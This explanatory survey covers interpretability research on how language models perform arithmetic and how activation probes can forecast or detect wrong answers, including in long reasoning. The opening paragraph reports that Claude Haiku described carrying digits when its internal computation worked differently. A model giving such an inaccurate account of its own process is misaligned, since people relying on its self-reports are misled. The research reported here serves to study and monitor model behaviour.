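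The step from 6 and 9 to 5 works like a line in a memorised addition table, and no part of the graph carries a 1. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learned to do them through a separate process. People building a dashboard therefore could not find out how a model adds by asking it.

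The two paths also suggest how a sum could go wrong. If the rough path had given 88 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, so the answer would have had the right last digit but been ten too low. This is a guess based on the structure of the circuit, since Haiku gets 36 + 59 right, but another model described below does make errors of this kind.

The same features also work outside plain sums. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in the middle of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so Haiku has to add 36 to 1959 to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and would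 end at minute 45.

Reuse like this would help a capability profile, because a developer who found a faulty entry in the model's addition table could expect mistakes in citations and timetables as well as in sums. But the model first has to recognise that a citation calls for addition and pick out the two numbers, and Lindsey and colleagues leave how it does so to future work. Many of the errors that matter to an accountant could arise at this stage.

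They also acknowledge that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published cases are successes, and that the substitute network copies Haiku imperfectly.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated whether models learn a method that works for every sum, as children learn column addition, or memorise the answers. They studied four open models, Llama 3 8B in most detail. Each problem applied one of the four basic operations to two numbers of up to 300, such as 226 − 68.

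They first looked for the parts of the model involved in arithmetic. They ran the model on one problem and on an unrelated one, such as 21 + 17, then copied the activations of a single part from the second run into the first. If the answer changed, that part was involved. A few attention heads, which are parts that copy information from one token to another, bring the two numbers and the operation to the equals sign. The answer forms there in the second half of the network, and a probe could read it accurately only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

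In those later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's success. Each one becomes active on a recognisable kind of problem, and many then raise the scores of particular answers. For example, one neuron is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

The researchers examined such patterns and listed the types of rule by hand. A neuron may respond when one of the numbers or the result falls in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder when divided, or matches a digit pattern, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place. Other neurons respond when the two numbers are equal, and some favour a small set of results in division.

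An algorithm then compared every neuron with every rule. If the rule "the result is between 150 and 180" covers 2,000 problems, for example, the algorithm takes the 2,000 problems on which the neuron has its strongest effect and counts how many the rule also covers. An overlap of 1,400, or 70%, would count as a match, because the researchers set the threshold at 60%. For each operation, the algorithm matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one rule. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that this figure depends on the threshold and on a list of rules that people compiled by inspection.

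None of the rules can solve a problem alone. For 226 − 68, the neuron for results from 150 to 180 boosts the scores of 31 numbers, including the correct answer, 158. Suppose a second neuron boosts numbers ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178, and a third boosts numbers from 110 to 160. Only 158 gets a boost from all three, so it has the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work side by side in no particular order.

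To test whether the model relies on the rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. On problems to which that rule applies, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. It fell less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further because other rules still favoured the right answer. In a second test, switching off neurons from all the rules that apply to a particular problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of other rule neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

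Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 arithmetic problems that Llama 3 8B gets wrong with 50 it gets right. The failed problems had more rule neurons on average, not fewer as the researchers first suspected. All the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly stronger for the problems the model got right. The model has the right rules for the problems it fails, but their combined push is a little too weak, so a dashboard that mapped the rules would not show these failures as gaps.

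It would be hard to build a monitor for wrong sums from this. The difference between the two groups is small, and calculating the total requires knowing the correct answer. Without it, a monitor could add up the pushes towards every possible answer and measure the margin between the top two. But the model's probability for its answer already reflects that margin, so the monitor would probably add little.

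Ordinary testing gave a clearer profile of the models' strengths and weaknesses. Llama 3 8B got 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions. The much larger Llama 3 70B got 97% of additions right, 99% of subtractions and multiplications, and 73% of divisions. The fact that both models use a bag of rules does not explain why the larger one is better at multiplication and so much worse at division.

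### Numbers on a circle

The rules for last digits have a geometric counterpart. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) ran GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, on the numbers from 0 to 360 and searched its activations for repeating patterns. They found parts of the activations that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and added a period of 100, partly because people count in tens. Another part grows steadily with the number.

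A pattern that repeats every 10 numbers works like a clock face with ten marks, on which 6, 16 and 36 all sit at the same mark. Combined with the part that grows steadily, it gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, where the height shows the size of a number and the direction shows its last digit. With all four periods, the activations for a number a are approximately

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

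The square brackets hold nine numbers, and C is a fixed table of weights that turns them into the model's thousands of activations.

Adding two numbers on such a clock means adding their angles. The marks on the ten-mark face are 36 degrees apart, so the number 36 sits at the mark for 6, at 216 degrees, and 59 sits at the mark for 9, at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, and 180 degrees is the mark for 5. The full turn doesn't change the position, so the last digit is correct without any carrying. On the face with a hundred marks, which are 3.6 degrees apart, the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342 degrees, the mark for 95.

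Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix to add or only has it in its activations. They changed the first number in an addition problem and ran the model on the changed problem. They then replaced the activations for that number with values calculated from the helix for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. It rose by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 when they used the model's real activations for the original number and 3.1 when they used a polynomial curve with as many terms. Removing the helix from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing the activations altogether.

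In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices of the two numbers to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. The researchers could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 build the sum's helix, but they suspect the layers use trigonometric identities such as cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b).

The helix for the sum fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified method. Nikankin and colleagues see such repeating patterns as one part of a larger mechanism. The two accounts are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that is active when the sum is at the 5 position in a pattern that repeats every ten numbers is following the rule "the result ends in 5". The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a collection of such neurons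 should be called an algorithm.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's analysis of GPT-J's mistakes is more useful for a dashboard. GPT-J got 19.5% of the sums of numbers below 100 wrong. When its wrong answer was a number, it was ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. Failing to carry would make answers that are ten too low especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but a statistical test found no such pattern.

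They traced the errors to the late layers that turn the helix into an answer. The scores of possible answers rise and fall with a period of ten, so when the right answer is 95, both 85 and 105 also score highly. The scores also tilt towards smaller numbers, which makes 85 the more common mistake and explains why GPT-J does worse when the numbers are larger. The two paths in Haiku would also suggest errors like these, with the last digit right and the size slightly off.

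The mechanism helps account for part of GPT-J's capability profile, since the model is less reliable on larger sums and tends to be off by ten when it is wrong. However, the researchers learned this by testing all 10,000 sums, and used the mechanism to explain it afterwards. Measured accuracy also depends on the range of numbers and the wording of the prompt. GPT-J scored 80.5% in this study, which added an instruction to output only a number, but 23% in tests by Nikankin and colleagues, which used numbers up to 300 and no instruction. A profile that reported 80% accuracy on addition would need to specify both.

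### When two probes disagree

A monitor might catch wrong sums without anyone understanding how the model adds, if the model's activations contain the correct total, or some trace of it, when it makes a mistake. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) looked for such a trace in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, as it added three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000.

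Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the first token of its answer is the hundreds digit. The researchers recorded the activations at the equals sign, the last token Gemma processes before writing that digit. They trained one probe to predict the digit Gemma was about to write and another to predict the correct digit.

Gemma normally gets about 99% of these sums right, which leaves few mistakes for training the probes. Sun and colleagues therefore collected 800 sums on which it was wrong about half the time, spread evenly over the first digits from 2 to 9. They trained the probes on 70% of the sums and tested them on the other 240.

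One type of probe, modeled on a clock face, uses two sets of weights to turn the activations into a point on a flat surface, then reads the digit from the point's direction. Each digit gets 36 degrees, so 252 degrees means 7 and 288 means 8. A linear probe, which has to place the digits along a straight line, failed. In the last few layers, the circular probe predicted the digit Gemma gave about 92% of the time, which was about as accurate as two more flexible probes. All three also predicted the correct digit more than 90% of the time, although Gemma was wrong on half the sums.

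As an invented example, suppose Gemma is about to write 705 as the answer to 468 + 337, which is 805. At the equals sign, the probe for the hundreds digit Gemma will write gives an angle of 250 degrees, which converts to 6.9 and rounds to 7. The probe for the true digit gives 290 degrees, which converts to 8.1 and rounds to 8. Because the two digits differ, the monitor flags an error before Gemma has written any part of the total.

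This kind of alarm can miss a wrong sum or flag a correct one. If the probe for the true digit also gives 7, the alarm doesn't go off and the user gets 705. If Gemma is about to write 805 correctly but that probe gives 268 degrees, which rounds to the digit 7, the alarm goes off by mistake.

Sun and colleagues built five detectors. Three compare separately trained probes in this way, one trains a pair of probes together, and one is a small network that predicts right or wrong directly. Most were right more than 90% of the time and the best about 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test set had only 240 sums, so the best score has a margin of error of about three points either way. Results were similar with subtraction mixed in, with numbers of up to five digits, and on Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters.

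The detectors also worked on sums inside word problems. The researchers took GSM8K problems that need only addition, put in new three-digit numbers, and had Gemma write each step as an equation. Detectors trained on these steps were 80% to 90% accurate, and detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on the word problems. The trivia probe in *No Answer Needed* failed on GSM8K, but its task was harder. It had to judge a whole problem from the question, while these detectors judge one written sum at a time.

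Finally, they used the detector to correct mistakes. It flagged 200 of 685 steps, of which 178 were wrong and 22 right. After each flagged step, they added a short remark that it looked suspicious and had Gemma redo it. This fixed 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. Telling Gemma that the step was definitely wrong fixed fewer errors and made one correct step wrong. Passing the flagged sums to a calculator would have fixed all 178 errors. They do not report how many wrong steps the detector missed, but since roughly half the steps in the set were wrong, it was probably a hundred or more.

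### How much the 90% is worth

The accuracy figures come from a set of sums in which half were wrong by design. In ordinary use, Gemma made 3,329 mistakes in 319,972 sums, about 1%. When errors are that rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones.

The balanced set raises another problem, because Gemma's mistakes may share an obvious trait that random correct sums lack. Nearly all of the mistakes had a wrong hundreds digit, about two thirds had a wrong tens digit and only 16% had a wrong last digit. This pattern would be expected if many of them were small slips near a round hundred, such as writing 593 instead of 603, which gets only the last digit right. In that case a detector could score well by recognising sums that land near a round hundred, without detecting the error itself. Sun and colleagues compared their detectors only with guessing. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier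 that sees only the two numbers, like the text classifier in *No Answer Needed*.

The detectors also check only the first digit of the answer. That is enough for nearly all of Gemma's mistakes on three-digit sums, since all but one of the 3,329 had a wrong hundreds digit. It would miss more mistakes on other problems. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that models often get the first digit right but struggle with the middle and last ones, above all in multiplication. A monitor for long answers would have to read the activations again before every digit.

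The detectors also work only late in the model's computation. In Gemma's early layers, they were no better than guessing. For the corrections, Sun and colleagues read layer 25 of 26, when the model has finished almost all the work on the digit. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, found similar timing in a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, retrained to do column arithmetic. Replacing part of its activations with the average for a different digit changed the output in 79 of 80 additions when done after layer 20 of 24, and in none when done at layer 15 or earlier. The model had apparently not computed the digit by layer 15, so a probe could not have read it there. Detecting an error this late still leaves time to stop and call a calculator, but it can't help anyone decide beforehand whether to give the model a column of figures.

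Most chatbots do not write their working as neat equations. When Sun and colleagues let Gemma reason in its own words, their best detector was right 72% of the time. A live monitor would probably do worse. The researchers took each reading just before the first digit of a result, and they used another model to find those places in the finished text. A live monitor would have to recognise that a result was about to start without seeing the text that follows.

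### Does the probe find the answer or work it out?

When a probe gives the true digit and the model writes a wrong one, the probe may have learned to add. Its training data consisted of sums with their correct first digits, and the activations contain the two numbers being added. The probe's correct digit therefore doesn't establish that the model had the right answer and failed to use it.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. They trained probes at layer 5 to read the digits of the two numbers, and these succeeded 88% to 100% of the time. Probes for the true total became accurate only in much later layers. The researchers argue that if the probes were adding, they should have found the total as soon as they could read the numbers.

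The argument is reasonable but incomplete. A small probe would struggle to learn three-digit addition from 560 examples, so its failure at layer 5 shows only that it can't do the whole sum. By the late layers, the model may have done most of the calculation, for instance by adding the hundreds digits and estimating the total. A probe could then complete the sum even if the model never represented the right answer. Sun and colleagues hold a similar view, that the probes most likely refine partial, noisy information about the result.

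The circular probe is the best evidence that the probes do little calculation themselves. It has just two sets of weights and reads off a direction, so it can calculate far less than the flexible probes, yet it did about as well. The low success rate of the corrections is weak evidence against this. If the activations had already contained the complete right answer, a second attempt might have succeeded more than 12% of the time.

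A probe that warns of wrong sums is useful whether it does part of the arithmetic itself or reads correct information that the model holds but fails to use. The difference matters much more for extending the method to other skills. If the probe does part of the task itself, the method will work only on tasks that a small classifier can learn, and simple programs already give the right answer for many of those. If the model does hold correct information that it fails to use, similar probes might catch mistakes in legal or medical answers, where no calculator exists. The evidence from addition doesn't show which is true.

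### How often the leading models get sums wrong

The usefulness of an arithmetic warning also depends on how often a model gets sums wrong, which varies greatly with how the model works.

Without written steps, even strong models fail at multiplication as the numbers get longer. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, had 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, answer multiplication problems immediately. Most solved more than 90% of problems with three-digit numbers, but the frontier models failed at five-digit problems. Four-digit problems fell in between, and one large open model, Qwen3.5-397B, got 90.6% of them right after seeing ten worked examples. A capability profile would be informative here, because two extra digits turn a task the model nearly always gets right into one it nearly always gets wrong.

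Models that can reason in writing do far better. In October 2026, Mohsenvand gave ten models 220 problems, with room for about 32,000 tokens of output. The problems were sums of two numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 207.

All three models got every product right, as well as every sum shorter than 300 digits. Their mistakes were all on the 40 sums with 300 or 1,000 digits, of which GPT-6.1 Sol solved 37, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 27. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its right ones, and it had plenty of tokens left when it gave them. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, solved between 149 and 199 problems and failed the rest mostly because they ran out of tokens.

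In May 2025, no model tested in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check, could multiply two nine-digit numbers. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 scored 35 out of 35 on multiplications up to that size, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 10. The top three presumably wrote out their reasoning, since models that answer immediately fail on five-digit problems. A panel that rated long addition 70% reliable could still be accurate for a weak model, or for one that answers without writing out its steps, but it would mislead users of a leading model that does write them out.

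The mistakes of earlier models may still explain those that models make when they answer without showing their work. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on sums of up to 100 digits, and told them to write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Two kinds of error accounted for 63% of GPT-5's mistakes, 88% of Claude's and 92% of Gemini's. In one, the model misaligns the two numbers, as if one had shifted by a digit or more. In the other, it carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

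Errors on close carries seem to be independent. If a model gets each one wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)^n. In random numbers about 19% of columns are close carries, so a 1,000-digit sum has roughly 190. A model that gets 90% of such sums right would get only about one close carry in 1,800 wrong. If the pattern found by Bie and colleagues holds for the newer models, no reading of the activations taken before the answer could identify which sum will fail, because the error hasn't happened yet. Such a reading could at best give the probability of an error, which anyone can estimate by counting the columns that add up to 9 or 10.

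GPT-5 was noticeably better at adding numbers whose length was a multiple of three, a pattern users would not guess. Its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits, so other lengths leave a shorter group at the end, which seems to make it easier to misalign the numbers. A profile with a single score for long addition would hide this difference.

Mohsenvand shows a way to do arithmetic that needs no reliability estimate. A retrained Qwen3.5-0.8B sees only three cells of a written calculation at a time, and ordinary code moves it from column to column. The model handled all 2,446 possible views correctly, so each step will be right however long the calculation is. It solved all 220 problems. Mohsenvand also proves that, in general, no finite set of tests can give this guarantee for models that read their own earlier steps, as in a chain of thought. The method therefore depends on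 dividing a task into few enough pieces to check one by one, which is possible for column addition but hard to imagine for summarising a contract.

In practice, most developers would let the model run code. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was far more accurate than any other model they tested, because it usually calculated the sum with a short program. It still made mistakes when it skipped the program or copied the result wrongly. Errors can also occur before the calculation starts. Mohsenvand trained another version of the small model to send calculations to the checked procedure, and it set up the wrong calculation for about 7% of new word problems. A detector for faulty addition would miss these errors because the addition itself is correct.

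## Does the prediction hold when a model reasons at length?

On a hard problem, a leading model's chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens. The model can make a mistake and correct it, or abandon a good approach for a bad one. A probe that reads activations at the end of the question has no information about these later steps, so it can predict the outcome only to the extent that the question determines it.

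In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measured how far into a wrong attempt a model gets before the attempt is lost. They had two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reason through hard mathematics problems. For each wrong attempt, they restarted the model from the question and from points along its reasoning, usually 8 or 16 times each, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They treated an attempt as lost from the first point where the success rate was 10% or lower and stayed there.

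In more than half of the wrong attempts, the model had no real chance from the start, so a good forecaster could have predicted the failure from the question. In most of the others, it had a real chance at first and typically lost it 70% to 75% of the way through its reasoning. In the rest, it could still have reached the right answer from every point the researchers tried, so another attempt might well have worked. The researchers chose hard problems, so questions the model has no real chance of answering are probably rarer in everyday use.

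### The limit set by chance

Models pick tokens partly at random, so even a forecaster that knows the exact success rate on every question will misjudge some attempts. For example, if a model gets half the questions in a test right 80% of the time and the other half right 20% of the time, a forecaster that knows these rates and predicts the more likely outcome for each question will still be wrong on about 20% of attempts.

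The model gets 400 of 500 easy questions right and 100 of 500 hard ones. So 80% of its right answers come from easy questions, and 80% of its wrong answers come from hard ones. If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the probability that the right one comes from an easy question and the wrong one from a hard question is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and in that case the forecaster ranks them correctly. With probability 0.32, both come from easy questions or both from hard ones. The forecaster then gives them the same score, which counts as half a correct ranking and adds 0.16. The AUROC is therefore 0.80.

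The same calculation gives 0.95 for rates of 95% and 5%, and 0.60 for rates of 60% and 40%. A probe that scores 0.78 could therefore be close to perfect or could be missing a lot, and the AUROC alone doesn't show which.

The invented example is fairly close to how real models behave. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports that rerunning a model at the same settings left each problem's success rate almost unchanged, so it makes sense to treat the rate as fixed. The results of two attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.36 in the invented example (the variance of the two success rates, 0.09, divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, 0.25).

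Developers can reduce the role of luck by having the model answer a true-or-false question five times and reporting the majority answer. A success rate of 80% then rises to 94%, and one of 20% falls to 6%. This raises the best possible AUROC from 0.80 to 0.94 but takes five times as much computation. Cencerrado and colleagues removed luck entirely by making their models always pick the most probable token, so this limit on AUROC doesn't apply to their results.

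Guessing sets a similar limit on multiple-choice tests. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) derives it for a model that either knows the answer or picks an option at random. If such a model scores 70% on questions with four options, it must know 60% of the answers and guess a quarter of the other 40% correctly. Even a perfect detector of knowledge can't distinguish its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones. The best possible AUROC is

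K/a + (1 − K)c/2a

where K is the share of answers the model knows, c is the chance of a lucky guess and a is the accuracy. In this case it is 0.6/0.7 + (0.4 × 0.25)/1.4, or about 0.93. Agreement between repeated answers, a common sign of correctness, scored below the limit in all sixteen combinations of eight models and two benchmarks.

These limits apply to warnings about single answers. A capability profile needs only the success rates, which the forecaster in the first example gets exactly right.

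### What happens as reasoning effort rises

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations recorded after the model read the question and before it began reasoning. They first tested whether such probes detect what is difficult for students or what is difficult for the model. They used problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition for school students, which had difficulty ratings based on students' results, and measured how often each model solved them. They then trained one probe to predict the students' difficulty ratings and another to predict the model's success rate.

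The probes' scores are rank correlations, which are 1 if two lists put the problems in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The probes predicted human difficulty well, scoring 0.83 to 0.87, but scored only 0.40 to 0.64 for the models' own success rates. A classifier based on the words in the question scored 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for the models' success rates.

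Measurement accounts for part of the gap between the two kinds of difficulty. The human ratings come from large numbers of students, while the success rates of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, come from five attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem half the time, five attempts will come out all correct or all wrong in one case out of 16. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) warns that researchers who take such raw pass rates at face value mistake sampling noise for real differences between problems. Noise can't explain the whole gap, though, because the probes for the Qwen2.5-Math models still reached only 0.64 with fifty attempts per problem.

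GPT-OSS-20B has low, medium and high reasoning effort settings, so the forecast can be compared as the same model reasons for longer. The rank correlation between the forecast and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high, while the probe for human difficulty stayed at 0.83 or 0.84. The model also wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so a long chain of thought is a poor sign that the model is likely to fail.

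Lugoloobi and colleagues report a similar decline for a simpler prediction, whether the most common of five answers will be right. The average AUROC over three mathematics tests (MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025) fell from 0.78 to 0.70 to 0.64. The results for individual tests, which also include AMC, are less uniform.

| Test | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
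| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

The forecast didn't weaken at all on MATH. Most of the fall in the average score comes from AIME 2025, where the model at high effort got 28 of the 30 questions right, so the forecast's score of 0.375 there depends on two wrong answers. Without that test, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. A more flexible probe seemed to restore the signal at high effort, averaging 0.76, but that average depended on its score of 0.858 on the same 30 questions. The decline on AMC is better evidence that extra reasoning makes success harder to forecast, because it is based on almost 3,000 problems.

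In a comparison of two 7-billion-parameter models built on Qwen2.5-7B, the probe predicted less well on the one trained to reason at length. On the version trained to follow instructions, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH and 0.78 on GSM8K. On the version that DeepSeek trained to imitate the long reasoning of its R1 model, it was 0.74 on MATH and 0.64 on GSM8K. These probes were trained on mathematics problems, which may be why they did better on GSM8K than the trivia probe that failed there.

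Chance might account for some of the decline. If reasoning lifts the success rates in the example from 80% and 20% to 99% and 90%, the perfect forecaster's AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.72, because few questions are still beyond the model and most of its remaining mistakes are due to chance. Five attempts per problem are too few to show whether this happened with GPT-OSS.

Di Cicco's probe predicted which LiveCodeBench tasks a model would solve, but Di Cicco did not compare it with a text classifier. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested code, and they made that comparison on two small Qwen coding models, predicting whether at least one of five programs would pass. Their probes scored 0.91 and 0.90, and the word-based classifier scored 0.86 and 0.84. For the model trained to imitate R1, the classifier scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81. Most of what these probes detect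 about a programming task is therefore also in its wording.

### Using the forecast to save money

A forecast made before a model answers can be used to choose which model gets the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router, a program that sends each question to one of five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the R1 imitator, or GPT-OSS-20B at one of its three effort levels. A probe for each option estimates the chance p that it will succeed. The router picks the option with the highest p − λc, where c is the option's usual cost on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much cost matters.

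On the 5,000 MATH problems, GPT-OSS at high effort got 92.0% right for $40.00, and the router got 91.7% right for $10.35. The paper's claim of about 70% savings rests on comparisons like this one. But GPT-OSS at medium effort, without the router, got 91.4% right for $11.78, so most of the saving comes from not using high effort, which hardly improves accuracy on this test.

Using the probes, the router got 93.0% right when it ignored cost, more than any single option, for $28.37. A router that knew in advance which options would succeed would get 95.7% right for $6.37, so better forecasts could both raise accuracy and cut cost. On GSM8K the router barely helped. It got 94.6% right for $0.55, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone got 94.5% right for $0.43.

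### A few words into the reasoning

If the question alone doesn't determine whether a model will answer correctly, researchers can apply a probe after the model starts to reason. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, Joey David read the activations of Qwen3-8B after only four tokens of reasoning and predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84, whether its answer would be right.

Much of that score reflects how hard the problems were. The model solved 85.1% of the 750 easy problems and 32.1% of the 750 hard ones, so predicting success from difficulty alone would give an AUROC of 0.77. The probe's AUROC within each group is a fairer measure, and it was 0.77 for the easy problems and 0.72 for the hard ones. David also stopped every response at 512 tokens, and 566 reached that limit. If unfinished responses counted as wrong, the probe was partly predicting how long the model's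 responses would be.

Jan Kirin set a stricter test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The 2.6-billion-parameter model Ouro-RLTT had to judge whether statements in logic puzzles were true, false or unknown. As reported earlier, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758 after 48 tokens. The model's confidence in the tokens it had written reached 0.515, and a classifier that counts words in the question and those 48 tokens reached 0.641.

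Kirin then trained a stronger text-based predictor, a language model called DeBERTa, on the same text. It reached 0.770, level with the probe. So a good enough model can predict from the visible reasoning about as well as a probe can from the activations. But DeBERTa's score was less stable. Some responses give more than one final answer, and when Kirin marked each response by its first answer instead of its last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe stayed at 0.777.

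Puzzle difficulty also explained a lot. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, Kirin combined the model's confidence with six facts about each puzzle, such as the length of the proof it needs. This predictor scored 0.681 without using the activations, while the probe scored 0.683. Combining the two raised the score to 0.734, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. One of the six facts was which option is correct, so a predictor used in practice would have less information.

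Comparing a right and a wrong response to the same puzzle removes the effect of difficulty. In 73 such pairs, the probe scored the right response higher 74% of the time, and the word-counting classifier did so 75% of the time. In a larger set of pairs, the probe did well mainly where the wrong response stated its answer first (76%, against 52% for the other pairs), so it seems to have detected hasty answers more than faulty logic. On GSM8K problems, it picked the right response in 53% of pairs, and in 57% with a related version of the model. Neither result is clearly better than chance.

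### Following the reasoning to the end

Probes predict correctness better as a model gets closer to its answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six open models, of up to 70 billion parameters, that try several routes to a solution and state an answer at the end of each. They used a probe to judge whether each intermediate answer was correct. On new problems from the same test, the probe usually had an AUROC above 0.7, and its estimated chances of a correct answer were mostly within about 10 percentage points of the actual success rates.

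They also took readings before each intermediate answer appeared, using a model with 8 billion parameters. The probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way towards the answer, 69% halfway and 74% just before it, compared with 79% at its best. Most of the improvement came at the very beginning and the very end, so a display that updated throughout would show little change for most of the wait. On single problems, though, the change can be abrupt, as in examples from *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) where a probe that predicts the final answer becomes accurate partway through the reasoning.

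The probe's scores carried over well between two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, but not to logic puzzles, where a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.56. On the harder AIME problems, probes trained on the easier tests still ranked answers fairly well, at 0.69 and 0.76, but their percentages were off by 25 to 28 points, so displaying them would be misleading.

Even a probe applied at the end of the reasoning misses many failures. Subhnil and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both of their Qwen3 models, while a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks itself, reached 0.78 and 0.77. With a 50% cut-off, the probe for the 8B model classified as correct 47% of the wrong attempts that another try might have fixed and 81% of those that went wrong along the way. A display that updates as the model reasons would most need to catch the second kind.

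They also tried to find the step at which an attempt became hopeless. For the 4B model, no single probe beat a rule that always picked a late step based only on the length of the reasoning. The average of five probes beat the rule in one of two training set-ups. The labels for this step are unreliable because they depend on 4 to 16 restarts at every second step, and the noise may hide some of what the probes detect.

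### An open set of tests

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks for comparing methods that analyse a chain of thought. Most of the tasks use Qwen3-32B, and none involves predicting whether the answer will be right. They cover related questions, such as whether the model is about to stop reasoning, how undecided it is, and whether it is heading for an answer it rarely gives. To label the examples, the researchers often ran the model dozens of times from the same point, because a single run can't separate the model's tendency from chance.

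One study compared probes on activations, a word-counting classifier and GPT-5.2, which read and judged the reasoning. On unfamiliar inputs, only the word-counting classifier and a probe that weighs the activations of every token scored significantly above chance on average. All the trained classifiers scored better on average than any version of GPT-5.2, but the margin was small and the average covers only seven tasks.

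The probes did best at predicting whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within 100 tokens, with AUROCs above 0.90 on unfamiliar inputs. GPT-5.2, which read the text, did worse than chance. It predicted that the model would stop in 93% to 100% of those cases, but the model stopped in only half. So activations can reveal something that a strong model misses when reading the text, though the researchers tried only a few prompts and think a better text reader is possible.

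The methods did poorly on the two tasks closest to predicting mistakes. In one, they had to decide whether a single chain of thought led to the model's usual answer or to its rare one, and they scored close to chance. In the other, they had to estimate how undecided the model was partway through a multiple-choice question. The best probe explained 42% of the variation on questions like those in its training data, but on unfamiliar questions every method did worse than always guessing the average. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that the methods still detect something about confidence but put it on the wrong scale, as happened with Zhang and colleagues' percentages on AIME.

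### What is left of "in advance"

If the only aim is to warn a user about the coming answer, a reading taken while the model is answering can replace an earlier one. The later reading draws on more information, and generating a few dozen tokens first takes little compute. It can also shorten the wait. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the model once the probe gave an intermediate answer a high probability of being correct, the model used up to 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

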